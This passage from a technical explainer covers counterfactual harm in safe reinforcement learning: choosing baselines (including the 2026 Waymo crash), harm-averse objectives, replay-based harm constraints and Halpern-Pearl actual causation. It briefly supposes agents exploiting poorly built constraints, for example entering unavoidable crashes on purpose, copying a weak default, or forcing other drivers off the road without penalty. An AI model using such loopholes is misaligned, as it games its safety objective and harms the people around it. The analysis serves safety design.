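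Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start and relying on the task reward to protect good results. In the belt example, the designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact instead of once for moving it. This seems the better choice for safety constraints as well. Under stepwise inaction, a robot that has entered the icy alley too fast has already been penalized for the crash at the end, so it has no reason to steer toward a hedge instead of a pedestrian.

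### A default policy

A designer can also compare the agent's conduct with a more sensible default than doing nothing. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they note that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. A designer might instead choose hard braking. A later section describes a training constraint that uses a default policy of this kind.

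The baseline policy in the 2020 paper represents what happens by default and need not be safe, since it is used to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. A safe default instead sets a standard, and the agent is held responsible for any harm that meeting the standard would have avoided. In both cases, an agent that copies the default exactly is held responsible for no harm. If the default is hard braking and a van is following too closely, the robot can brake for no reason, cause a rear-end collision and incur no penalty. Training may also teach it to brake hard whenever harm seems likely.

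The default shouldn't come from the agent's own habits. CARGO, the method from the merging-traffic experiments, uses a safer version of the car's current policy as its reference, so it assigns a car less responsibility for a risk the more consistently the car takes it. In the earlier example, a car that sped up half the time had a responsibility of 1.76 when it did so. If the same car sped up 99% of the time, the formula would give a reference risk of about 2.86 and a responsibility of 0.14, even though the action and the danger were the same.

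### A competent human

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road between stopped cars during school drop-off and reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. Against this baseline, the car caused no counterfactual harm, and Waymo presented the difference as a safety benefit.

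Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has video from the car and from a school camera. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms the speed of 17 miles per hour and the braking but gives no impact speed. The figures of 6 and 14 miles per hour come from Waymo. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that the 14 is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former federal adviser on road safety, called on the company to release one.

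The figure of 14 also depends on how quickly the modeled human reacts. Waymo described the model as peer-reviewed but didn't name it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, thinks the comparison is similar to NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing one parameter of NIEON's response time is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo sets a lower, stricter value for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles.

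Koopman's main objection is that the comparison starts too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), Koopman argues that such a model measures the reaction to a child who is already visible and leaves out whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand, with children and double-parked cars all around.

A rough calculation shows how much the baseline driver's speed matters. If a human driver takes one second to react, brakes at 7 meters per second squared, and slows from 17 miles per hour to 14 before hitting the girl, she must have appeared about 8.9 meters ahead. At that distance, the same driver would hit her at about 8 miles per hour if traveling at 15, the limit in a zone that had ended about 40 feet before the crash site, and would stop about 1.5 meters short of her if traveling at 12. The crash therefore doesn't count against Waymo's car if the baseline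 is an attentive driver traveling at 17, but counts entirely against it if that driver had already slowed to 12.

The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether, earlier in the drive, the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (NHTSA, 2026).

In June 2026, Waymo announced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), that could in principle answer Koopman's objection. According to Waymo (2026), ReD can also anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict. The company offers research code under a license that allows non-commercial benchmarking, so outsiders can test the model. To apply it to the Santa Monica crash, they would still need to know where everyone was and when.

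They would also be using the model in conditions that its published tests don't cover. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, compare it with human data in three situations, none involving a pedestrian: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the lane, and a car fails to yield at an intersection. Waymo employed four of the seven researchers and paid for part of the university's work, according to the disclosure in a 2025 preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*.

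Even a well-tested human baseline gives an agent no incentive to do better than a human. If Waymo's car had braked late and hit the girl at 13 miles per hour, it would still have done better than the human baseline of 14. A designer who wants the agent to use its faster reactions needs a stricter comparison.

### The best available action

The strictest comparison is with the best action the agent could have taken, which holds it responsible for all avoidable harm. The result depends on how far back the search for a better action goes. If it goes back to the start of the day, the best way to avoid harm is usually to stay home, so the baseline encourages overcaution. Koopman came close to looking back this far when he told Axios that a careful driver might have taken a different route altogether. If the search covers only actions from the present state, an agent can escape responsibility by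 first getting into a position where no action would prevent the harm, as the robot does when it enters the icy alley at full speed.

The designer must also decide what information to use when identifying the best action. In the forked alley, the best action in hindsight is always to take the safe branch, so every crash counts against the robot, even though it can't see the ice. It is fairer to compare the robot with the best policy that uses only its own sensors, but someone then has to find that policy.

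### How everyone else would have responded

The second choice matters whenever other people react to the agent. Suppose car A pulls out of a side road in front of car B, and B swerves into a lamp post, causing a harm of 1. If B had kept going, it would have hit A, causing a harm of 3. If A had waited, B would have driven past.

| Case | What A does | What B does | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Pulls out | Swerves | 1 |
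| A waits, B responds | Waits | Drives on | 0 |
| A waits, B's action stays fixed | Waits | Swerves | 1 |
| A pulls out, B acts as if A had waited | Pulls out | Drives on | 3 |

Suppose driver A pulls out instead of waiting, and driver B swerves to avoid A and hits a lamp post. We can compare this with what would have happened if A had waited. If B can respond to A's waiting, B doesn't crash, so the crash counts against A. If B's action is held fixed, B still swerves into the lamp post even though A is not in the way, so A's choice makes no difference. An agent trained on the second comparison could force other drivers off the road without penalty.

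Letting others respond also has drawbacks. The designer needs a model of how B drives, and A becomes answerable for B's bad reactions. If A had only edged forward legally and B had panicked, the crash would still count against A. (A later section covers rules that define a proper response on the road.) Holding others' actions fixed is a reasonable approximation for about a second, but it works less well when the comparison starts earlier. A driver who had slowed down a block before the school would have reached the girl's position later, but the calculation above assumes that she appeared at the same distance.

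Chance needs different treatment from people's reactions. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. The baseline therefore has to use the same random circumstances as the actual run, as the abduction step does, rather than an average over possible outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

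A designer may also want to know how much of an action's effect came through other people. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines this using three worlds. In the first, the agent takes the alternative action and everyone responds. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the agent repeats its actual action, but selected others act as they do in the first world, while everyone else acts as in the second. The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second.

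The last row of the table shows the third world for the junction. Waiting lowers the total harm by 1, but its effect through B is 3 − 1 = +2 because B's swerve prevented worse harm.

Their main test is a simulated hospital, where an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. If a different recommendation would have saved a patient whose treatment failed, it may have been a better treatment, or it may only have prompted the clinician to step in. The researchers looked at alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was set fairly high, close to 40% of those available to the AI would have raised it by more than 0.75 through the clinician's response alone.

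A follow-up divides up the whole effect. It might seem that the total should equal the effect through other agents plus the effect with their actions fixed, but at the junction these are +2 and 0, while the total is −1. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that does work:

total effect = effect through later actions − reverse state effect.

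The reverse state effect is the harm in the third world, where all later actions are changed, minus the harm in the first world. Here it is 3 − 0 = 3, which gives 2 − 3 = −1.

In one hospital case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. The method assigns 54.4% of this effect to the change in the patient's condition and 45.6% to the later responses of the clinician and the AI. It then divides the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI by their Shapley values, which a later section explains. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these shares to adjust blame. A clinician who could foresee the effect on the patient, but not how the AI would respond, would bear 73.5% of the blame for that decision instead of all of it.

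These percentages rest on an assumption that data can't confirm. Like the two models of the automatic gate, two models of the hospital can fit every observation and still give different counterfactuals. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that the possible values of each variable have a known order and that increasing the hidden noise never moves the variable backward in that order. In a test where they knew the true model, using the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate.

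## Writing a constraint that counts only the harm the agent adds

After choosing a baseline, the designer has to build the comparison with it into the agent's objective. The simplest way is to compare averages, such as the rate of violations under the agent's policy and under the baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses two medical treatments to show what this comparison misses.

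Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate is 0.8 for both treatments (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 for treatment 1). The average treatment effect, the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it, is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both.

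Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but some of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived. If treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered untreated, the patients it kills who would have recovered make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all patients. Treatment 1 therefore does no harm, while treatment 2 does a harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors favor treatment 1 for this reason.

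Their definition compares the actual outcome with the one that a default action would have produced. Let x be the context, a the agent's action, y the outcome, ā the default action and U the utility of the person affected. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, x, Y*) − U(a, x, y))],

where Y* is the outcome under the default action. The expectation covers whatever remains uncertain about Y* once we know what actually happened. Computing it takes a counterfactual query with the default action as the alternative. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

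Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average advantage over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximizes average utility considers only this difference, so it will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

To change this, they subtract a penalty for harm from the utility:

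V = U − λh.

Here λ is a penalty per unit of harm, like the multiplier in the earlier sections, but it applies only to harm that the default would have avoided. The agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and treatment 1 scores 0.8, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

A penalty on risk doesn't have the same effect. In another of their examples, Alice has put $80 into an investment that returns $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a side trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. A risk-averse assistant that maximizes the mean return minus a multiple of the variance never makes the side trade, whatever the multiple. If the multiple is 0.004, the side trade scores 110 −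 0.004 × 10,000 = 70, and canceling scores 80. The assistant cancels because it is penalized for market swings it did nothing to cause, much as the robot in an earlier section stayed in the depot because it was penalized for other people's violations.

A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. On that comparison, the side trade does no harm, but multiplying the investment does because it makes any loss larger. The assistant never cancels the investment. It multiplies the investment if λ is below about 12 and makes the side trade if λ is higher, because each additional multiple adds $100 to the expected return and about $8.30 to the expected harm.

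### Why a penalty on outcomes can't replace the comparison

A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by penalizing outcomes that usually indicate harm. In the two-treatment example, subtracting an extra 0.5 for every death after treatment 2 lowers that treatment's score by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same amount as the harm penalty when λ is 1.

Now suppose the treatments are reformulated and swap properties, so that treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, and treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both recovery rates are still 0.8, so the agent would learn nothing new from retraining on recovery data. It still prefers treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

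Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome, which includes the ordinary costs in a constrained decision process. For every such objective, the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that a policy that maximizes the objective is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would have been at least as good on average and done less harm. The theorem requires a default action and at least two alternatives, and the outcomes must matter enough that no choice among these actions is better regardless of what happens. If λ is positive, the harm-averse objective is never maximized by a needlessly harmful policy.

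The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but doesn't estimate how often one would occur in practice. The guarantee for the harm-averse objective also assumes that the agent has the right causal model. After the treatments swap properties, an agent still using the old model would choose the wrong treatment too, and recovery rates alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Richens and colleagues also applied their objective to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomized trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptom severity, with random variation in the response. The default action is a dose of zero, so harm means that a patient does worse than they would have without the drug.

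The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Near the top of the curve, small gains in average effect come with large increases in expected harm. A lower dose cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average effect, and a smaller reduction in dose halved the harm while giving up 0.2%. These figures come from the fitted model, not from patients observed at both doses. They assume that the same random terms apply to a patient at either dose, which a trial can't check if each patient gets only one.

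A penalty on variance also lowered the dose in this model, because responses vary more at higher doses. Richens and colleagues then changed the model so that untreated patients' responses varied widely and larger doses reduced the variation. In that version, the penalty raised the dose above the one with the largest average effect, which made treatment less effective and more harmful.

### From violations to harm, one constraint at a time

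The examples so far involve a single decision, but a robot makes thousands, and the harm may come many steps after the action that led to it. Vaskov and colleagues extended the idea to this setting in "Do No Harm". They believed it was the first use of counterfactual harm in constrained reinforcement learning.

They measure a violation with a function g(s), which is positive if state s breaks the constraint and zero or negative if it doesn't. For a collision constraint, g might be how far the robot has intruded into an obstacle, with negative values for the distance to spare. Let G(π) be the largest value of g over the rest of a run under policy π, with later values discounted. The ordinary constraint is then

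E[G(π)] ≤ 0.

If enough runs start outside the viability kernel, where nothing the robot does can prevent a violation, no policy satisfies this.

One remedy is to allow as much violation as a default policy μ, such as braking hard, would produce:

E[G(π)] ≤ E[max(0, G(μ))].

The default policy always satisfies this constraint, so the problem has a solution. But the expectation averages over all starting states, so a robot can crash where it could easily have stopped, as long as it does better than the default elsewhere.

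The next version makes the comparison at every state s that the robot visits. Vaskov and colleagues call it the clipped conditional average treatment effect:

E[G(π) | s] − max(0, E[G(μ) | s]) ≤ 0.

"Clipped" refers to taking the maximum of G(μ) and zero. If hard braking would stop the robot two meters short of a wall, G(μ) is −2, and without clipping the robot would have to stay two meters away, whereas with clipping it only has to avoid hitting the wall. Clipping makes the constraint less conservative without permitting any more violations on average.

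This version still averages over chance. Suppose the robot is approaching a parked van and can either brake or swerve. On half its approaches, hidden ice lies straight ahead and braking fails. On the other half, the ice is to the side and swerving fails. Each crash has a severity of 1, and braking is the default. Swerving and braking both have an average severity of 0.5, so the constraint allows swerving, even though half the time it leads to a crash that braking would have prevented.

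The harm constraint compares the two policies in the same circumstances, ξ:

H(s) = E[max(0, G(π, ξ) − max(0, G(μ, ξ)))].

This form applies when the designer can reproduce the circumstances exactly. The inner maximum has the same purpose as before. The outer one prevents good results in some circumstances from canceling harm in others. Swerving now has a harm of 0.5, which comes from the approaches with ice to the side. The constraint requires the largest discounted value of H over a run to be zero in expectation, so the agent must add no harm in any circumstances that can arise.

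### What happens outside the viability kernel

In an earlier example, the robot was traveling down an icy alley at 3 meters per second, 4 meters from the wall at the end, and could brake at only 0.5 meters per second squared. Suppose g is the energy of the impact per kilogram, which is half the square of the speed. If the robot brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 2.2 meters per second, and g is 2.5 joules per kilogram. If it doesn't brake, g is 4.5.

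An ordinary constraint penalizes the robot by at least 2.5 whatever it does. The harm constraint imposes no penalty if the robot brakes and a penalty of 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 if it doesn't. On dry ground, where braking would have stopped the robot in time, the penalty for not braking would be the full 4.5. So the penalty falls as the crash becomes harder to avoid, but the robot still has a reason to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

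The problem has a solution from any starting state because the robot can always copy the default. Then G(π, ξ) equals G(μ, ξ), and the harm is zero whether or not there is a violation. The designer doesn't have to keep unavoidable violations out of training, and such violations no longer push up the multiplier. The constraint also covers the moments before the robot entered the alley, when braking would still have worked. (A later section discusses agents that enter hopeless states on purpose.)

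One problem with requiring exactly zero harm is that it can rule out a policy that prevents many more violations than it causes. In the van example, suppose the ice is instead straight ahead on 90% of approaches and to the side on 10%. Swerving would cut the crash rate from 0.9 to 0.1, but the constraint forbids it because it would still cause a harm of 0.1. A fixed penalty λ per unit of harm, as in Richens and colleagues' objective, could allow it. If each crash subtracts 1 from the score, swerving scores −0.1 − 0.1λ and braking scores −0.9, so swerving is better as long as λ is below 8. A designer who prefers a strict constraint needs a default that swerves when swerving is less likely to crash.

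Second, harm can't be negative, so under the usual update rule the multiplier never comes down. It keeps rising as long as any harm remains, for instance from random variation in the robot's actions. This is a milder form of the runaway multiplier described in an earlier section, because here the robot can reduce the harm that drives the multiplier up.

### Replaying the same circumstances

To estimate harm, the algorithm has to find out what the default policy would have done from each state the agent visited. It does this in five steps:

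1. Run the agent for a stretch in the simulator, and record the states and the random disturbances.
2. Go back to one of the recorded states and make a copy of it.
3. From the copy, run the default policy for N steps with the recorded disturbances, so that a patch of ice or a gust of wind affects both runs alike.
4. Estimate how bad the rest of the default run would be with a neural network that has learned the default policy's typical violations.
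5. Subtract the default's worst violation from the agent's, with both clippings, and repeat for every state visited. The largest discounted result is the harm for the run.

With the neural network, the algorithm doesn't have to simulate every alternative to the end, but the network's estimate is an average over chance outcomes. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the replayed steps and the network's estimate. As the result depends more on the network, the method comes closer to comparing averages, and the guarantee that copying the default does no harm becomes less exact.

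If the disturbances are hidden, the designer has to infer them from the recorded states, which is called the abduction step. Vaskov and colleagues assumed that the simulator reveals the disturbances.

### Experiments with a rover and a truck

They tested the constraints on two simulated tasks. In one, a rover drives around a U-shaped corridor that may be slippery. Its default policy brakes hard and steers toward the center. In the other, a truck parks a trailer of unknown wheelbase among obstacles. Its default policy brakes hard and keeps the wheels at their current angle. The truck's constraint gives more weight to faster collisions.

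After training, they tested each policy from 20,000 random starting states. The default policy couldn't avoid a violation from 50% of the rover's starts and 22% of the truck's. In the table, "recall" is the share of starts safe under the default policy that are also safe under the learned one. "Success" is the share of starts safe under the default policy from which the agent reached its goal safely, and "harm" is the probability that the agent did worse than the default would have. Each constraint has one version that limits the size of the violation or harm and one that limits its probability.

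| Constraint | Rover: recall (%) | Success (%) | Harm (%) | Truck: recall (%) | Success (%) | Harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, size | 93 | 92 | 10 | 91 | 90 | 18 |
| Ordinary, probability | 96 | 96 | 5 | 94 | 91 | 16 |
| Default's average allowed, size | 96 | 96 | 6 | 80 | 79 | 23 |
| Default's average allowed, probability | 97 | 97 | 4 | 93 | 92 | 19 |
| Clipped average effect, size | 97 | 97 | 5 | 92 | 90 | 14 |
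| Clipped average effect, probability | 98 | 89 | 3 | 93 | 92 | 18 |
| Harm, size | 96 | 96 | 5 | 94 | 93 | 11 |
| Harm, probability | 99 | 99 | 2 | 93 | 93 | 17 |

A harm constraint gave the best results in both tasks, but which one worked best differed. For the rover, limiting the probability of harm worked best, and limiting its size did no better than an ordinary constraint on the probability of violations. For the truck, limiting the size of the harm worked best, and limiting its probability did no better than the ordinary constraint. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the truck does no harm in a collision only if it brakes exactly as hard as possible, which the learned policy rarely does because it adds random variation to its actions. The rover can avoid harm more easily, by steering toward the center.

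The ordinary constraints did fairly well, even though their agents trained only from starts that the researchers had chosen as probably safe. The better version matched the best recall on the truck task but had more severe violations. Two published methods that also trained from probably safe starts did no better than this version on any of the three measures. The constraint that averages over starting states had the weakest result, a recall of 80% for the truck, as expected from the argument against it.

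With a state-by-state comparison, harm is 2% for the rover and 11% for the truck, compared with 4% and 16% under the best constraint without one. The tables don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. A designer with a new task would also have to guess which version of the harm constraint to use, or train with both.

Replaying the default policy and training the additional networks increased training time by 5% for the rover, with five replayed steps, and by 25% for the truck, with four. Vaskov and colleagues warn that the extra time could be significant with a longer replay or a simulator that needs more computation.

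### When the default policy is weak

If the default is poor, the constraint permits avoidable harm, because copying the default always counts as harmless. Suppose a pedestrian steps out too close for the delivery robot to stop, but it has room to steer around her. If the default is only to brake, a robot that brakes and hits her does no harm by this measure.

The experiments suggest how often this could matter. Vaskov and colleagues report a "discovery rate", which is how often the learned policy avoided a violation and the default didn't. It was 1% to 3% for the rover and 6% to 9% for the truck, whose default never steers around anything. The agents found these better maneuvers anyway, perhaps because a crash also keeps them from reaching the goal. Where the task reward doesn't depend on avoiding the violation, an agent would have less reason to look for such maneuvers. Vaskov and colleagues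 suggest adding evasive steering to the truck's default and propose learned defaults for future work.

The default also determines which harms the agent must prevent. If the default is to ring a bell at crossings, a robot that stays silent is responsible for the collisions with cyclists that the bell would have prevented. If the default is to stay silent, the constraint gives the robot no reason to ring.

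### Learning from records instead of a simulator

Hospitals and road operators often have records of past decisions but no simulator to replay them in. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate harm from such records. Their harm rate is the probability that an action gives a worse outcome than a reference action for people in the same state. The reference can be one fixed action or the action a reference policy would take. They subtract a multiple of the harm rate from each recorded outcome, then train an agent on the adjusted data in the usual way.

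The difficulty is that the records show only one outcome per decision. Li and colleagues assume that the outcomes under the two actions follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the agent's action has mean outcome r and standard deviation σ, and the reference action has mean r′ and standard deviation σ′, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The records can supply everything in the formula except ρ.

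Suppose the agent's action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. With ρ = 0, the harm rate is 36%. It falls to 31% with ρ = 0.5 and 13% with ρ = 0.9. With ρ = 1, the action is better by exactly 1 for everyone and harms nobody. These models would all produce the same records, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

They did this with 60-month records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained without regard to harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. Across three values of ρ and three penalties, the harm-averse policies had harm rates of 6.5% to 13.0%, and their outcomes were 6% to 19% lower. The first policy's reported harm rate is 26.8% at every value of ρ, although the formula makes harm depend on ρ. The comparison therefore seems to vary ρ only in training, so it doesn't show how much the measured harm would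 change if ρ also varied in the evaluation.

This method also compares only the outcomes at the current step. If an action causes a crash ten steps later, the method would not count it as harm when the agent takes it. Vaskov and colleagues' replay can catch such a case, but it needs the simulator.

### Judging an agent's harm from its behavior

An outside evaluator may have only a record of what the agent does and what follows, without the agent's causal model or a simulator. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an evaluator can infer from such a record. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where the evaluator observed it.

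Even then, the observer can't pin down how much harm the agent expects to do. Suppose an outcome is either good or bad, and let p be the probability of a bad outcome under the agent's decision and q the probability under the default. Harm happens when the agent's decision gives a bad outcome and the default would have given a good one. Its probability lies between

max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q),

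and without further assumptions the data can't narrow this range. (The theorem as printed gives the limits for a different event, in which both decisions lead to a good outcome. These are the limits for the event defined in its proof.)

For both medical treatments, p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, so the harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The true values, 0 and 0.1, are both in this range, and an observer can't tell from recovery rates which treatment has which. The range is more useful when the agent has more violations than the default. In the first section, the delivery robot had twelve collisions per thousand deliveries when it cut the corner and seven when it slowed down. If slowing down is the default and no delivery has more than one collision, cutting the corner harms between five and twelve deliveries per thousand. An evaluator can establish the minimum of five without knowing what caused any of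 the collisions.

Predictions for a new environment are even weaker. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and they construct two internal models that both fit all of its observed behavior. The models differ on patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other the rates are 40% and 80%. An observer therefore can't predict from past behavior which treatment the AI will choose for them.

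Bellot and colleagues show that watching the agent in several environments gives limits at least as tight as watching it in one. But they also prove that past behavior can't rule out any decision if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how. So a good safety record in one city doesn't by itself show that the robot will avoid harm in another. An evaluator who wants more certainty needs to examine the agent's causal model or test the agent in the new conditions.

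### Several learning agents

Vaskov and colleagues tested only single agents and left teams to future work. They expect that handling several agents may require parts of a rival definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues, which the next section describes. The designer would also have to decide whether the other agents can respond during the replay.

Later methods for teams use similar comparisons, but mostly for reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes rerunning a task without one agent and crediting that agent with the difference in the team's reward. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses counterfactual rewards for each agent. Its safety multipliers, however, depend on the violations that the agents observe, and the method averages these multipliers across the team. All the agents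 therefore have the same penalty weight for violations, whoever caused them.

*Who is Responsible?* (2024) applies counterfactuals to safety violations. It examines how likely a violation would have been if some of the agents had acted as safely as possible at a given moment while the others did what they actually did. The method explains a violation after the fact but doesn't train the agents to avoid it.

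CARGO, the method from the merging-traffic experiments, comes closer to a harm constraint for teams because its corrections depend on the risk each car adds compared with a safer policy. But it compares summaries of risk over several possible futures instead of replaying the same circumstances under both policies, so, like the clipped average effect, it can miss harm in one future when a better result in another cancels it out.

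## Handling harms that would have happened anyway

Counterfactual harm is zero whenever the baseline would have turned out just as badly. This is right for Tuesday's collision, because the ice would have sent the robot into the bollard at any speed, but wrong when the agent itself does damage that someone else was ready to do.

Suppose the delivery robot takes a shortcut, rams a ticket machine at 9:00 and wrecks it. A saboteur would have wrecked the same machine at 9:01. This is preemption, in which one event causes an outcome before a backup cause can. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes act together. For example, two robots might ram the machine at the same moment, each hard enough to wreck it alone.

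Under the but-for test used in law, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the first case, either the robot or the saboteur would have wrecked the machine without the other. In the second, either robot alone would have been enough. By this test, nobody caused the damage in either case.

An objective built on this comparison penalizes an agent less for a harm if an adversary would have caused it later anyway. If the replay is long enough to include the saboteur, Vaskov and colleagues' harm constraint penalizes the robot only for wrecking the machine a minute early. If violations lose 0.1% of their weight for each second of delay, that is about 6% of the penalty for wrecking a machine that nobody else threatened. The robot then has little reason to avoid the shortcut when it sees the saboteur. Two robots trained this way could also each receive a smaller penalty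 because the other would have caused the same harm.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies it. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. To argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't. The modified definition therefore lets us hold facts fixed, but only those that were true in the actual situation.

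Let M be a causal model, u the hidden circumstances, and φ the outcome. X can stand for one event or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that φ does not happen if we change X to x′ and hold W at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
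- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 removes irrelevant details. Halpern notes that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

To apply the definition to the ticket machine, we need five variables, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. R means that the robot rams the machine, and S that the saboteur is waiting. The other three have equations:

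- RW = R (the robot's blow wrecks the machine)
- SW = S and not RW (the saboteur wrecks it, if it is still intact)
- D = RW or SW (the machine ends up wrecked)

In the actual scenario, SW is 0 and the other variables are 1. AC1 holds because the robot rammed the machine and the machine is wrecked. For AC2, we change R to 0 and hold SW at 0, because the saboteur did not wreck anything. D then becomes 0, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because R is a single event. The ramming is therefore an actual cause.

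The saboteur is not a cause of the damage. If we change S to 0, the robot still wrecks the machine, no matter which facts we hold fixed. The saboteur and the robot together are not a cause either, because the robot's action alone is enough and AC3 rules out the larger set.

When two robots ram the machine at once, the equation is D = A or B, where D is the machine being wrecked and A and B are the robots' actions. If only A is changed, B still wrecks the machine, so A fails AC2, and B fails it for the same reason. Changing both saves the machine, so the pair is the actual cause, and each action is what Halpern calls part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. An investigator who wants to know whether a robot was involved should therefore check whether its actions are part of a cause.

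Under this definition, an agent still does not cause harm that was unavoidable. For example, the robot's speed was not a cause of Tuesday's collision because, with the ice held fixed, the collision would have happened at any speed.

The result in the saboteur case depends on RW and SW. If the designer leaves them out and writes D = R or S, the model can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, and the saboteur counts as part of the cause despite never touching the machine. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports this, and that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate this principle. For the ticket machine, such evidence might be a camera recording that shows the saboteur arriving after the crash. Halpern doesn't claim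 to have proved the modified definition correct, and knows of no convincing way to do so. The case for it rests on its usefulness and its results in examples like these.

### A definition of harm based on actual causes

Causing an outcome is not yet harming someone, since the outcome may be good or no worse than the person could expect. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, therefore add a utility u for each outcome, between 0 and 1, and a default utility d with which to compare it. They also make causation contrastive. Action x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if x′ would have led to o′ with some set of facts held fixed, as in AC2. An action x with outcome o harms a person if:

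- **H1:** u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2:** For some alternative x′, x rather than x′ causes o rather than a better outcome o′.

The harm is strict if it also meets a third condition:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have followed x′ with nothing held fixed.

Suppose a working ticket machine has utility 1 for its owner, a wrecked one has utility 0, and the default is 1. Ramming the machine meets H1, and it meets H2 because the machine would have survived if the robot had kept clear and the saboteur had done nothing. It also meets H3 because the saboteur would otherwise have wrecked the machine, which is no worse for the owner than what the robot did. The robot therefore strictly harmed the owner, although counterfactual harm over the whole day would be zero.

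In the case of the two robots, only the pair of actions is an actual cause, so the pair harms the owner and neither action does so alone. A designer who trains each robot only on the harm its own action causes would still miss this harm. To include it, the designer has to count any action that is part of a harmful cause, and then decide how much of the harm to assign to each robot. The next section covers how to assign it.

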